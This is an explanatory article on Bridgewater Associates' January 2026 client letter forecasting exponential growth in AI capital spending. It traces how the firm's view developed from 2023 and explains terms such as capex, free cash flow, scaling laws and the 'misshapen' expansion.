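# Bridgewater's January 2026 forecast of exponential growth in AI spending

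## Bridgewater, its client letters and the terms they use

In January 2026 Bridgewater Associates, one of the largest American hedge fund firms, forecast that big companies' spending on artificial intelligence (AI) would keep growing exponentially and would reshape the economy. Its three co-chief investment officers (co-CIOs), Bob Prince, Greg Jensen and Karen Karniol-Tambour, made the forecast in a letter to clients. Reuters reported on the letter on 26 January in *AI Frenzy Reshaping US Economy* (Saini, 2026). Technology companies were by then spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, chips and power, and investors disagreed about whether the boom could last.

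### A macro hedge fund and its clients

A hedge fund pools money from institutions and wealthy people and invests it under fewer restrictions than a mutual fund. It can borrow to enlarge its positions, trade derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) and sell short to profit when a price falls. Macro funds take most of their positions on whole economies, through interest rates, currencies, commodities and stock indexes, and focus less on picking individual companies. That is why, in the January letter, the co-CIOs cared about AI spending largely for its effect on growth, inflation and markets. They paired it with a second force, "modern mercantilism", Bridgewater's name for states using tariffs, industrial policy and coercion to increase national wealth and strength.

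Ray Dalio founded Bridgewater in 1975 in a two-bedroom New York apartment. The firm is now based in Westport, Connecticut, and managed about $102 billion in mid-2026 (Sen, 2026, *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*). Its flagship fund, Pure Alpha, returned 34% in 2025, the firm's most profitable year. Dalio sold his last shares in 2025 and left the board, so the January letter gives his successors' views, though journalists still write of "Ray Dalio's Bridgewater".

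Almost nobody reading about the forecast could have been a client. Bridgewater serves about 170 institutions and investors, among them pension funds, university endowments, charitable foundations, foreign governments and central banks, according to *Bridgewater Associates, LP*, a data vendor's summary of the firm's 2026 filings with the US securities regulator. Most of its funds require at least $10 million to get in, and 71% of its clients are outside the United States. (The same filings contain a second figure for the money under management, $150 billion. The regulator prescribes a different way of counting.)

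The three co-CIOs lead the firm's Investment Committee, which oversees risk and performance and decides who may make which investment decisions. Bridgewater says they are ultimately responsible for its investment strategy and results. Jensen is the most involved with AI. He leads the team behind a fund of about $4.5 billion that uses AI to make investment decisions, as Sen reported, and his name is on most of what the firm has published about the technology. Prince became chairman of the board in 2026. In November 2026 Canada's prime minister named Karniol-Tambour, a co-CIO since 2023, head of the country's new sovereign wealth fund, according to Dow Jones' *Canada Taps Senior Bridgewater Executive to Manage Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026).

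### What a client letter is for

Investors such as pension funds cannot follow every trade a hedge fund makes, so hedge funds send them letters and reports explaining the managers' thinking. Bridgewater's clients typically get a quarterly report with comments on their portfolio and the markets. They also get the *Daily Observations*, a research series that goes back to at least 1978 and has readers in government. Bridgewater says that Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, handed President Obama an issue from May 2009, in which the firm had written that the government's stress tests of the banks matched its own.

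Clients pay Bridgewater a percentage of the assets it manages for them, a share of the profits, or both. The firm therefore earns more when clients stay and add money, and a letter that explains a confusing year presumably encourages them to do so.

Bridgewater's *How We're Processing the New Investment Regime* is a shorter, public version of the January letter. The firm calls it "condensed highlights", and it includes, word for word, both of the long passages that Saini quoted. Bridgewater also sends out a free email newsletter, *Connecting the Dots*, with themes from its client research, and posts excerpts from the co-CIOs' quarterly calls. The dated list in Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that one excerpt, in which the same three people discussed AI and modern mercantilism, went up on 14 January. The theme was therefore public twelve days before Reuters reported the letter.

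Bridgewater chooses what goes into these versions, so readers who have only the highlights cannot tell whether the firm left out numbers, trades or qualifications from the full letter.

In the most important sentence of the long disclosure below the highlights, Bridgewater says it "may have a significant financial interest" in the positions, securities or derivatives it discusses. If a fund owns shares in chip makers and persuades other investors that spending on chips will soar, the shares may go up, and the fund gains whether or not the forecast is right. Traders call this talking one's book. Bridgewater certainly has some exposure of this kind. According to *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Keeps 16% of Its $23 Billion Stock Portfolio* (Beren, 2026), 16% of the firm's reported stock holdings were in funds that track the S&P 500 index. That is roughly $3.7 billion, and such funds own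 shares in all the biggest corporate spenders on AI. Prince also has a personal stake, since a trust in his name owns between 25% and 50% of Bridgewater's ultimate parent company.

Optimism is not the only possible bias in the forecast, though. A macro fund can also bet against the same companies through short positions and derivatives, so an outsider does not know which way the bias runs on a given day. The firm warns in the same disclosure that its actual positions "may, and often will, vary from its conclusions". It also has a reason to be right, because its fees depend on profits, and its co-CIOs wrote about the danger of a bubble in the same letter that forecast more spending. The letter is excellent evidence of what Bridgewater told its clients, and its estimates are those of a well-informed party with money at stake. Company accounts, official statistics and independent research are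 better evidence of what companies spent and what the economy did.

### The vocabulary of AI spending

Capital expenditure, or *capex*, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, such as data centers, chips and power equipment. It mostly excludes salaries and electricity bills. Suppose a company pays $10 billion for servers that it expects to use for five years. It reports the full $10 billion as capex immediately, but subtracts the cost from its profits at $2 billion a year. A company that is building heavily can therefore report healthy profits while its cash shrinks.

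For that reason investors also watch *free cash flow*, the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. If Acme's operations bring in $15 billion and it spends $10 billion on servers, it has $5 billion left for savings, debt repayments or payouts to shareholders. If it raises capex to $18 billion and nothing else changes, free cash flow is minus $3 billion, and Acme has to borrow, issue shares or draw on its savings.

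*Guidance* is a company's own public forecast of its spending or results. Acme might tell investors in January to expect capex of $10 billion to $12 billion, then raise the range in July. Jensen observed in *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, a client text that Bridgewater released in part in February 2026, that the largest AI spenders had continually exceeded both their own guidance and analysts' forecasts. News is *priced in* when market prices already reflect it. If everyone expects Acme to announce capex of $12 billion and has bought chip makers' shares accordingly, the announcement should bring those investors no further gain.

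"The four companies" are Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft. Jensen calls them the "Big 4 hyperscalers"; a hyperscaler operates very large data centers. Their combined capex is the usual measure of the AI build-out. This total includes what Microsoft spends on AI chips, but not the rent an AI developer such as OpenAI pays Microsoft to use them, which avoids counting the same chips twice.

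The money buys *compute*, the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. The two uses compete for the same chips, so a company that owns 100,000 and trains a new model on 60,000 of them has 40,000 left to serve its customers.

A *basis point* is one hundredth of a percentage point, so an interest rate that goes from 4.00% to 4.25% has risen by 25 basis points. A *contribution to growth* is the part of growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), in percentage points, that economists attribute to one kind of spending. Jensen put technology investment's contribution to US growth in 2025 at 50 basis points, or half a percentage point.

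If AI capex rises from $300 billion to $400 billion in an economy with a GDP of $20 trillion, the extra $100 billion is 0.5% of GDP, so it contributes 50 basis points to growth. If the whole economy grew by 2%, AI capex would account for a quarter of that growth. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. If $60 billion of the extra money went on foreign chips, the net contribution would be only 20 basis points. Only the increase in spending counts towards growth, so if companies spent $400 billion again the next year, the contribution would drop to zero. To keep adding the same half point to growth, AI capex has to rise every year.

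### What "exponential" means

In ordinary speech, exponential growth is just fast growth. In mathematics it is growth by a constant percentage per period, so that the absolute increase gets larger each time. If S(0) is spending in the starting year and g is the yearly growth rate, then spending after t years is

S(t) = S(0) × (1 + g)^t

At a growth rate of 50%, g is 0.5 and each year's spending is 1.5 times that of the year before. The time it takes for spending to double follows from the formula. Set (1 + g)^T equal to 2, take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides, and solve for T:

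doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The doubling time for growth of 50% a year is 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. For 25% a year it is about 3.1 years. Slow growth can be exponential too. For example, the balance of a savings account that pays 2% a year doubles in 35 years.

The table below compares three invented spending paths, all starting at $100 billion. Spending grows by 50% a year on the exponential path and by $50 billion a year on the fixed-amount path. The levelling-off path also starts with 50% growth, but the rate shrinks in proportion to the gap between spending and a ceiling of $400 billion, as might happen if the industry ran short of electricity, money or customers.

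| Year | Exponential ($bn) | Fixed amount ($bn) | Levelling off ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 | 213 |
| 3 | 338 | 250 | 279 |
| 4 | 506 | 300 | 335 |
| 5 | 759 | 350 | 371 |

After one year the paths are identical, and after two they are close enough that a change in accounting could hide the difference. By the fifth year exponential spending is more than twice as high as spending on either of the other paths. A single year of very rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that growth is exponential. A better test is whether the percentage increase holds up over several years. On the exponential path it stays at 50%. With a fixed yearly increase it falls from 50% to 17%. On the levelling-off path it falls from 50% to 11%, but the dollar increases grow until the third year, so someone who looked only at those would have missed the slowdown.

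Real spending never grows by exactly the same percentage each year, so analysts often use the average compound rate, g = (S(t) / S(0))^(1/t) − 1. This rate depends only on spending in the first and last years, so it can hide uneven growth in between. For example, spending that grows 80% one year and 25% the next has an average growth rate of 50%.

### The starting point

For the four companies, S(0) is about $410 billion, Bridgewater's count of their combined capex in 2025. Jensen gave the figure in the February text, and Reuters' *Big Tech to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026* (2026) repeated it. The figure leaves out every other company that builds data centers. It probably also includes some spending unrelated to AI, because companies report capex as a single total, and Amazon's includes warehouses. At a hypothetical growth rate of 50% a year, the four companies would be spending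 $3.1 trillion a year after five years. If their spending instead rose by the first year's increase of $205 billion every year, it would reach about $1.4 trillion.

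## How Bridgewater's view formed, 2023 to December 2025

### 2023: large effects, a long way off

In October 2023, Bridgewater expected AI to change the economy slowly. Its paper *Exploring How AI Will Impact the Economy* relied on the history of electricity and computers, which took one to three decades to raise productivity measurably. Much of the delay came from how companies used them. Factory owners, for example, at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and changed little else. The large gains came years later, when they spread their machines across the factory floor. Most of the studies Bridgewater had read put AI's peak effect about a decade or more away, and the firm had so far seen effects mainly in call centers and programming.

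The researchers did think AI would spread faster than electricity had, partly because using it typically required less capex. This conflicts less than it seems to with the firm's later forecast of a historic capex boom, because they were describing the businesses that would adopt AI, many of them through software they already used. They noted that a few large software companies would do most of the capital spending. How much those companies would spend became the firm's main subject only the following spring.

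In November 2023, *Assessing the Implications of a Productivity Miracle* (Jensen, Simon and Moriarty) considered a more extreme case, in which the marginal cost of many cognitive tasks (the cost of doing one more) fell close to zero. Whether that helps a seller depends on pricing power, the ability to keep charging more than a product costs to make. The internet made both software and news almost free to distribute. Software companies kept charging and earned enormous margins, while many newspapers shrank because they could not compete with free alternatives.

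Customers would gain too, through what the three called a "Model T effect". Ford's assembly line made cars cheap enough to create a mass market, and AI might do the same for legal advice, tutoring or custom software.

They also considered "explosive growth", an increase in the economy's growth rate by a factor of about ten. AI would do research that improved AI and enlarged the economy, and the richer economy would pay for still better AI. They judged this unlikely, partly because ideas get harder to find. The chip industry needs over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years. Running experiments and obtaining raw materials also take time, however clever the researcher. They would not rule out explosive growth, though, since even a tiny probability of it dramatically changes the average forecast for the coming decades.

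Jensen and colleagues admitted that all this was several steps removed from markets, but one of their remarks pointed towards the later forecasts. They wrote that the providers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had pricing power because the high cost of training a model kept competitors out. A company that wants this pricing power has to pay for training before it earns anything.

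### 2024: the spending comes before the benefits

By May 2024, Jensen thought AI investment could shape the business cycle (the economy's swings between expansion and recession) well before many companies used AI productively. He and Josh Moriarty argued this in Bridgewater's *Are We on the Brink of an AI Investment Arms Race?* (2024). Companies usually invest after their sales have risen, so investment follows the economy. But it can lead the economy if enough companies have both a motive for speculative bets and the money to make them.

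Jensen and Moriarty thought the largest technology companies had both the conviction and the money to invest heavily in AI. The companies' executives had begun to describe AI as a matter of survival, and their cash reserves were among the largest in history. A Census Bureau survey found that only 5% of American companies regularly used AI to produce anything, but Jensen and Moriarty thought this hardly mattered because a few very rich companies that believed in AI would be enough.

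Bridgewater's precedent for AI spending was the spread of computers and the internet in the 1990s, when business investment grew faster than in any other period of that length in the last 60 years. The firm thought that because AI spending was so concentrated, it could rise even faster, and with less connection to actual productivity gains.

Bridgewater predicted the acceleration before it appeared in the figures. Spending on AI chips and data centers was just under $100 billion in 2023, about 0.4% of US GDP. The big cloud companies' capex had reached a record share of the economy, but was still growing in line with its old trend. Bridgewater was confident that shortages would not hold back total spending, because a lack of chips would lead to spending on chip factories, and a lack of electricity would lead to spending on power plants. It conceded that existing uses of AI mostly did not justify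 the investment, and that the investment would fade if the technology disappointed.

Jensen next asked where such a surge would end. Bridgewater's *Is an AI Bubble Ahead of Us or Behind Us?* (2024) came out on 10 September, after the chip maker Nvidia had beaten analysts' estimates but its shares did not rise. Many investors concluded that the AI story was over, or at least fully priced in. Jensen, writing in the first person and taking sole blame for any "wild guesses", argued that the bubble was still to come.

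The argument is that the greatest bubbles need both a transformational technology and favorable economic and monetary conditions. Lower interest rates make future profits worth more today. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, and $74 at 3%. Lower rates therefore raise the price of companies whose profits lie far in the future, and they make borrowing cheaper. Rate cuts normally do little for shareholders, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tends to make them when the economy is sliding and profits are falling. But in September 2024 inflation was near the Fed's target, growth was reasonable and companies had plenty of cash, so the Fed could cut rates without a slump. Jensen and three co-authors found similar conditions behind the booms in car shares in the 1920s and internet shares in the 1990s.

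Jensen conceded that LLMs were "almost comically bad planners" and might run out of good text to learn from, possibly as early as 2026. But with help from other software, their accuracy on competition mathematics had risen from 6–7% to around 90% in three years. Jensen thought companies could get a lot out of LLMs by combining them with other tools, even if LLMs remained limited to narrow tasks.

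Bridgewater defined a bubble as prices and investment that companies' expected earnings no longer justify, and it did not think this had happened yet. Nvidia's share price had risen about as fast as its expected near-term profits, and the shares of companies that would only use AI had barely moved. The forecast of a "bubble ahead" was therefore optimistic, at least for the next few years, because it meant that shares had further to rise.

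The part about spending held up well. At the time, analysts expected six big technology companies (the four plus Apple and Tesla) to reach a little over $250 billion a year by 2026. By Bridgewater's count, the four alone were well past that in 2025.

### The "Barnes & Noble moment"

Jensen had also guessed at how the boom would spread beyond technology. A startup with very few employees and many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would at some point crush the established companies in some ordinary industry. Executives everywhere would then see AI as a threat to their survival, and "panic capex" would follow in nearly all sectors. Jensen estimated that executives would realize this in about 18 months, which would be March 2026, but warned against treating the number as precise.

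In January 2025, Jensen and Jas Sekhon (chief scientist of AIA Labs, Bridgewater's in-house AI group) defined the "Barnes & Noble moment" in *What China's DeepSeek Means for AI*. It is the moment when a serious competitor disrupts the leader of a non-technology industry, as Amazon did to the bookseller Barnes & Noble in the late 1990s. They expected AI adoption to then become as existential for everyone as it already was for Google and Microsoft, and "the true bubble" to appear. In their theory, a few technology companies spend heavily first, and everybody else joins them after that moment.

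The co-CIOs declared that the moment had arrived in a letter that Saini reported on 27 April 2026, about seven weeks after Jensen's 18 months ran out. That is very close for a guess made in 2024, but the firm was judging its own forecast and had loosened the test. In Bridgewater's *The Accelerating Resource Grabs in AI and Modern Mercantilism*, the public version of that letter, the upstart is Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic. The threatened businesses make application software, so they are not "non-tech" leaders. The co-CIOs still expected the rush of investment across other industries but could not yet point to it. Jensen may also have had a personal stake in the example, because the small print under the DeepSeek paper, fifteen months earlier, disclosed a private investment in Anthropic.

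### Two tests in early 2025

Bridgewater wrote its DeepSeek paper in response to the first serious scare of the AI boom. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released a model called R1 that rivalled OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and reasoning tests and cost users about one-twentieth as much. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. If good models were cheap to build and easy to copy, companies might have little reason to spend heavily on better ones.

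Jensen and Sekhon agreed that competitors could quickly turn near-state-of-the-art models into a commodity, which would make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to earn money from what they had already built. But they thought demand for compute would probably accelerate, because people buy more reasoning when it gets cheaper and customers were nowhere near having enough. They also expected Google and Microsoft to keep investing, since the threat to both companies had, if anything, grown. Jensen and Sekhon pointed out that DeepSeek's well-known $6 million figure covered only the final training run. They put the total at $100 million or more, including research, data, failed experiments and salaries.

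Spending kept rising in 2025, as Bridgewater had expected. A sceptic might object that its theory was becoming hard to refute, since it held that both expensive and cheap models would lead to more spending. Bridgewater did not clearly explain what would lead to less until November.

In April 2025, as President Trump's tariffs upset markets, the co-CIOs distinguished more sharply between the technology's prospects and those of its investors. Bridgewater's *Adapting to a New Reality* compares the state of AI to the internet around 1998. The internet eventually did almost everything its promoters had promised, yet US shares were among the worst assets to own over the following 15 years. Most of the leading internet stocks did worse than the market, and many of the eventual winners, such as Alphabet and Meta, were tiny or did not yet exist.

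The same letter's forecast for the economy and American assets was less accurate. The co-CIOs expected government policy to slow the economy, with a rising probability of recession, and saw exceptional risks to American assets. But by early November the S&P 500 was up roughly 16% for the year, and the co-CIOs credited AI capex with having "backstopped" growth.

### Autumn 2025: the "resource grab"

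From about October 2025, Bridgewater described the boom as a "resource grab", a race to secure scarce inputs, above all chips and electricity, before competitors take them. Jensen blamed OpenAI for starting it. According to TIME, OpenAI's deals that year for chips from Nvidia and AMD and for data centers from Oracle were worth roughly $1 trillion and would need 20 gigawatts of power, about what twenty large nuclear reactors produce. Other companies raised their own capex plans in response, and governments began joining in because they saw AI as a source of geopolitical power. The race matters to the forecast because a company that waits a year to see whether AI is profitable may find that competitors have already taken the chips and grid connections.

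The co-CIOs used the phrase critically in a client note on 3 November. In the public version, *The Tension We See in Markets*, they wrote that breakneck capex growth was great for current profits, but that it was uncertain whether the investments would ever produce enough cash. They added that investors were pricing in growth about as optimistically as at any time in nearly a century, apart from the dot-com bubble, and were paying little attention to the limits of the current wave of AI. Nishant and Saini, who covered the note for Reuters, took it as a sign of growing unease about a bubble.

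This was a large change from September 2024, when Jensen thought markets were pricing in too little. Bridgewater now advised clients to spread their risk across asset classes and found markets outside the United States, particularly in Asia, more attractive. Its forecast for spending did not weaken. A company can spend more every year and still be a poor investment, as owners of internet shares found after 1998.

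### Gemini 3 and the case for larger training runs

Later that month Google released its Gemini 3 model, and Bridgewater took it as proof that one of the main reasons to buy compute still held. Bridgewater's reasoning depends on how developers train an LLM. In *pre-training*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts it after each error. Most of its general ability comes from this phase. In *post-training*, the developer improves particular skills, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

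Researchers have found that the errors in pre-training decline along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and the size of the model together. A simple version of this *scaling law* is

E = a × C^(−b)

where E is the avoidable part of the model's error, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then cuts the error by about 11%, and to cut it by another 11% the developer needs ten times as much again. Equal steps of improvement require equal multiples of compute. So unless a lab finds better methods, it has to increase its compute exponentially just to keep improving at a steady rate.

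If the curve flattened, that reason to spend would disappear. Jensen and Sekhon (2025), in *Google’s Gemini 3 Means AI’s “Resource Grab” Phase Is On*, called a breakdown in the scaling of pre-training one of the biggest potential risks to the AI industry. Companies would still want compute for post-training, but they would need less in total. OpenAI and other labs had been having trouble with larger pre-training runs since 2024, and some observers had begun to suspect that scaling had a limit.

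Jensen and Sekhon estimated that Google had used at least two to three times as much compute to pre-train Gemini 3 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and possibly ten times as much. In Bridgewater's own tests, Gemini 3 was the biggest improvement in more than half a year. It had probably received less post-training than OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the larger pre-training run. A few days later, DeepSeek, a competitor, lent this some support when it said that its new model fell short of Gemini 3 because it had less compute for pre-training, and that it would scale up.

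Gemini 3 is good evidence, but not proof, that developers had not hit a ceiling at that scale. The compute figure is an outsider's rough estimate, with a range from two to ten. Google had also solved problems with data and training methods that had held others back, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from size alone. Gemini 3 is much weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase. But to forecast spending, it was enough that Google's rivals believed in larger training runs and had the money to try them, and that many large new data centers were due to open in 2026. In April 2026 Bridgewater told clients that the bet on scaling up both phases of training had worked, producing better models and profits.

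The paper also explains why companies without Google's cash could keep up. Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own chips and was exploring selling or leasing them to others, which threatened Nvidia's market share and high profit margins. Nvidia therefore had a strong motive to invest in OpenAI and other customers to keep them on its hardware. Jensen and Sekhon called this the implicit backing of Nvidia's balance sheet, and it was a major reason they thought OpenAI could raise the capital it needed. They concluded that 2026 and 2027 would bring "the biggest capex boom of our lives".

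### December 2025: the "more dangerous phase"

On 15 December, Jensen combined the forecast of more spending with the warnings about it in *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*. Jensen still thought that the bubble probably lay ahead and that investment was accelerating, but gave four reasons why the size of the boom had made it dangerous.

AI's exponential growth had taken place mostly in software and data, but now it also required data centers and power supplies to grow exponentially, despite many new constraints. In May 2024 Bridgewater had regarded bottlenecks mostly as places where money would go next, but by December 2025 it listed them among the dangers.

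The big technology companies had paid for most of the early phase out of their free cash flow, but exponential growth in capex would also require huge sums from outside investors. *Bridgewater warns Big Tech’s reliance on external capital to fund AI boom* (Nishant, 2025) cited a count by the bank UBS of $125 billion in financing deals for AI data centers and projects so far in 2025, up from $15 billion in the same period of 2024.

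This does not fit well with another of Jensen's claims. Jensen wrote that the people behind the boom would not stop because share prices fell, but only if they lost their belief in what AI could bring them. That is plausible for a company that spends its own cash, but a company that has to raise money from outsiders also depends on their beliefs, which tend to change when share prices fall.

Valuations had risen. A year earlier, the firm had thought most AI-related companies were measurably cheap compared with the most likely outcomes. Now their prices reflected expectations of significant, though not yet exponential, growth, and Jensen called the outlook favorable but "more nuanced". Bridgewater had been ahead of the consensus on spending since 2024, but analysts had now raised their capex forecasts to the level implied by the firm's projection of data center capacity.

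Finally, the US economy had come to depend on the AI boom. Jensen estimated that AI accounted for roughly a third of US growth in 2025, and the share would rise with investment. This dependence created what he called "a single point of failure".

Jensen then set out four ways in which the build-out could go wrong:

- The companies might not be able to raise enough capital. Jensen thought they would, but did not consider the question settled.
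- A breakthrough in how compute is supplied could make much of the new data center capacity obsolete. This differs from the DeepSeek scare, in which better software got more out of chips that companies already owned. If somebody invents a far cheaper kind of chip, the owners of the old ones are stuck with them.
- LLMs could stall, so that further progress would require a different approach that goes beyond language. Gemini 3 had made this look less likely, but only for the time being.
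- In the longer term, a populist backlash could lead to much more aggressive regulation, particularly if households blamed AI for their electricity bills. Jensen thought AI might become a central issue in the 2028 US election. In 2024 Jensen had expected serious regulation to follow a major disaster.

The firm considered none of these the most likely outcome, and Jensen attached no probabilities to them, so it is hard to tell how worried the firm was. The list also omits the most obvious risk, that customers might not pay enough for AI to cover the cost of building it. Jensen knew this objection well. He had listed "Where's the revenue?" among investors' doubts in September 2024, and the co-CIOs had raised much the same question in their note six weeks earlier. Perhaps Jensen thought weak revenue would show up as a shortage of capital, since investors would stop paying for the build-out.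 But by then the data centers would already be built and the debts would still be owed.

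## What the January 2026 letter said

In the public version of their November 2025 letter, Bridgewater's co-CIOs left open whether AI capex would accelerate or slow. In January they predicted that it would keep growing exponentially, but they devoted most of the January letter to the trouble they expected this growth to cause.

### The text and its date

Saini (2026), in *AI spending frenzy could reshape the economy, Bridgewater CIOs say*, dated the client note to Monday, 26 January. The co-CIOs had already made its argument on their fourth-quarter call with clients. The note is almost certainly the firm's quarterly letter for the end of 2025, because Bridgewater refers to a "recent CIO Letter" and looks ahead to 2026 in the public highlights, and the previous letter in the series covers the third quarter.

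Bridgewater probably sent out the highlights within a day or so of the Reuters story, since the banner image on the sign-up page for them has 27 January in its file name.

The full letter is not public, and the press coverage adds little to the highlights. Everything Saini attributed to the co-CIOs is also in the highlights, so Reuters may have seen nothing more. The co-CIOs gave more detail on the call, where they explained some of the reasoning that gets only a sentence in the highlights.

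### Two forces behind the spending

The co-CIOs expected the economy to keep expanding in 2026 because governments and AI companies had reasons to spend regardless of the business cycle, such as rearmament or a belief that their survival was at stake.

In Bridgewater's *Global Outlook*, the excerpt from the call, Karniol-Tambour explained how modern mercantilism leads to spending. The United States had fully adopted the approach in 2025, and most other countries responded by looking inward rather than raising their own tariffs. They could no longer rely on selling to Americans, and they worried about their supply chains and whether the United States would defend them. Germany, South Korea and Japan, which had long sent their savings abroad, were therefore making multiyear commitments to spend at home. The co-CIOs expected such spending to support almost every economy in 2026.

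On AI, the co-CIOs wrote that the largest companies believe they are in an existential race to build "the fountain of youth", and that some expect the winners to make civilization-defining progress within two or three years. Bridgewater was describing the companies' beliefs and did not adopt the timetable as its own forecast. The co-CIOs argued that if one company decided to spend more, the others would have to follow, because none could accept falling even a few months behind.

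That argument explains why spending would rise, but not why it would rise exponentially. On the call, Karniol-Tambour gave a separate reason, the scaling laws. They better justify the word "exponential", but they apply to compute, and the forecast is about spending. If the price of compute falls quickly, a company can double its compute without doubling its budget.

Karniol-Tambour also expected governments to join the hyperscalers as buyers for reasons of national security, and other companies to follow once they felt threatened, as in Jensen's theory of the Barnes & Noble moment.

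### A "misshapen" expansion

The co-CIOs use "misshapen" to describe an expansion in which total output grows well while most workers gain little and prices rise. In a more typical expansion, companies hire people to meet demand, the new employees spend their wages, and other companies hire in turn. AI capex leads to less of this hiring and spending because so much of the money buys equipment.

Bridgewater's *The Evolving New Paradigm and Implications for Investors* (2026), an April presentation for prospective investors, estimates that one gigawatt of data center capacity costs $47 billion, including $26 billion for chips and only $6.2 billion for construction. About $25 billion of the total ends up in US GDP. Foreign companies make most of the networking equipment and server racks, so that money leaves the country. Much of the money for chips stays in the US as profit for Nvidia, but Nvidia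 spends little of it.

The presentation measures the effect on jobs as *labor intensity*, the number of employees per million dollars of real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation). Suppose, using made-up numbers, that labor intensity averages seven across the whole economy and is two for data center investment. An extra $100 billion of ordinary GDP would then come with 700,000 jobs, and an extra $100 billion from data centers with 200,000. GDP rises by the same amount in both cases, so someone who looked only at growth would miss the difference in jobs.

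The co-CIOs added that the jobs AI capex does create are highly specialized and local. An office worker in Ohio doesn't benefit, for example, if a developer in Texas bids up the pay of electricians who can wire a data center.

The co-CIOs expected prices to rise for two reasons. The build-out would compete with everyone else for chips, electricity and other physical inputs. Modern mercantilism would make countries buy from suppliers that are not the cheapest and build factories that duplicate existing ones elsewhere, which the co-CIOs called "double dos". They thought AI would eventually lower prices by raising productivity, but that inflation from building it could get out of control first.

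They "suspect" that the result is a uniquely large gap between GDP growth and the conditions most households face, but the highlights contain no measure of the gap. The expansion would be uneven even if AI replaced no one, because the build-out itself needs so few new workers. Jensen, in *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, treats displacement by AI as a further risk to employment.

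The idea remained central to the firm's letters. In July 2026, Bridgewater's *From Our CIOs* described the expansion as "durable but uneven" and the economy as "K-shaped", a common term for one in which some groups keep gaining while others fall behind.

### Why policy would stay too easy

A central bank normally raises interest rates when growth is strong and inflation is above its target. In a misshapen expansion, hiring is also weak, which is a reason to keep rates low. Governments are under pressure to help households whose wages buy less. The co-CIOs therefore expected interest rates to stay too low and government support too generous for an economy already in an investment boom.

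Cheap money would then encourage people to speculate on shares and finance more AI deals, which could produce a bubble. It could also overheat the economy, pushing total demand above what the economy can produce and raising prices generally.

The co-CIOs also saw government debt as a danger. They wrote that no "magic number" marks when debt becomes unsustainable. A government can keep borrowing as long as somebody will buy its next bond at an interest rate it can afford. They thought no developed country had reached its limit yet, but that many were getting dangerously close.

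They also feared a political backlash. Populist parties were gaining support, and governments had become more willing to intervene in the economy. If a few companies took most of the gains from AI, voters might demand that the state tax those companies heavily or even nationalize them.

All of these risks grow the longer the boom lasts, so an investor who accepted the forecast of exponential growth in AI capex had reason to worry more each year. The prediction about central banks is the weakest part of the letter's argument. A central bank focused mainly on inflation might raise rates despite weak hiring, and the co-CIOs themselves said monetary policy could tighten in 2026.

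### What the forecast left open

The public text includes no growth rate for AI capex, no dollar figure and no end date for the growth. It also does not specify which companies or kinds of spending count. "Reshaping the economy" is even vaguer, although the passages on jobs and prices give some idea of what the co-CIOs meant.

On 7 January, Jensen and two colleagues, Danny DeBois and Adam Zimbler, published a paper on AI capex. According to Buyside Digest, a site that summarizes investors' letters, the paper gave the firm's estimate that AI capex would add 140 basis points to US growth in 2026 and 150 in 2027. In February, Bridgewater estimated that technology investment would add 100 basis points in 2026. The firm may have measured something slightly different or lowered its estimate.

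The January estimates fit poorly with the word "exponential". If spending grows by a constant percentage, the yearly increase, which is what contributes to economic growth, grows by that percentage too. At 50% a year, a contribution of 140 basis points in 2026 should be followed by roughly 200 in 2027. The estimate of 150 for 2027 looks more like spending that rises by a nearly fixed amount each year. The estimates could still be consistent with exponential growth if, for instance, a growing share of the money goes on imports, but the mismatch is not apparent from the highlights.

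The forecast also does not distinguish between higher prices and larger purchases. The co-CIOs wrote that shortages of physical ingredients, not a lack of demand, would limit AI capex. But shortages raise prices. If companies spend 50% more on chips that cost 20% more, they get only 25% more chips. So spending could keep growing exponentially for a while after the build-out had slowed.

The highlights leave out one limit that Jensen had raised in December, the supply of capital. On the client call, Bridgewater estimated that AI's capital needs in 2027 would exceed those of the entire US corporate bond market in the current year. By July the co-CIOs were also saying publicly that the expansion depended on investors' willingness to finance it.

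The co-CIOs did not say what would prove their forecast wrong, but it would clearly have failed if the four companies had spent no more in 2026 than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Slower growth would be harder to judge, because a fixed yearly increase can look almost the same as exponential growth for the first year or two.

The co-CIOs' reasoning could be wrong even if spending rose. For example, a company might cut its spending plans without suffering any harm, or might not respond when its rivals raised theirs. The claim about the economy would look wrong if this were an ordinary boom, in which hiring kept up with GDP and chips and electricity became no scarcer.

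### Three open questions

The co-CIOs named three questions that would decide the outcome. One was how much the new regime would raise productivity (output per hour of work), and how soon. They noted that share prices reflected expectations of strong growth, while bond prices reflected expectations of low inflation. Both expectations can be met if productivity rises, because the economy can then produce much more without running short of workers and materials. If productivity does not rise, either growth disappoints and shareholders lose money, or growth brings inflation and bondholders do. Higher productivity would also help governments outgrow their debts. The co-CIOs could easily imagine AI eventually exceeding expectations, but saw many ways it could disappoint first.

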